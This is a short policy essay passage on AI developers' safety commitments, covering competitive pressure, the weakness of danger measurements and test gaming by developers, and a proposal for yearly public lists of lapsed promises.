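AI has few leading developers, which should make it easier to agree on common rules and notice who breaks them. Even so, these developers may find it harder to restrain themselves than nuclear operators, a larger group of regulated utilities. Nuclear operators gained little when a rival fell behind, whereas an AI company that slows down may lose customers to one that doesn't.

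Measurement is the weakest point. Outsiders can check whether a company has published a framework, but there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. Fixed test scores would help, although the car makers' experience is a reason to change the tests often and to check how models behave in actual use. A developer that has to stay below a set score could train its model to do well on that test without making it much safer.

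The AI industry has no routine way to detect lapsed promises. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies announce the results of their climate targets on set dates, as they do with their profits. AI companies could similarly publish a yearly list of every promise that had fallen due, including any they had dropped. If OpenAI had done this in 2024, it would have had to explain what happened to the fifth of its computing power that it had promised to safety research.
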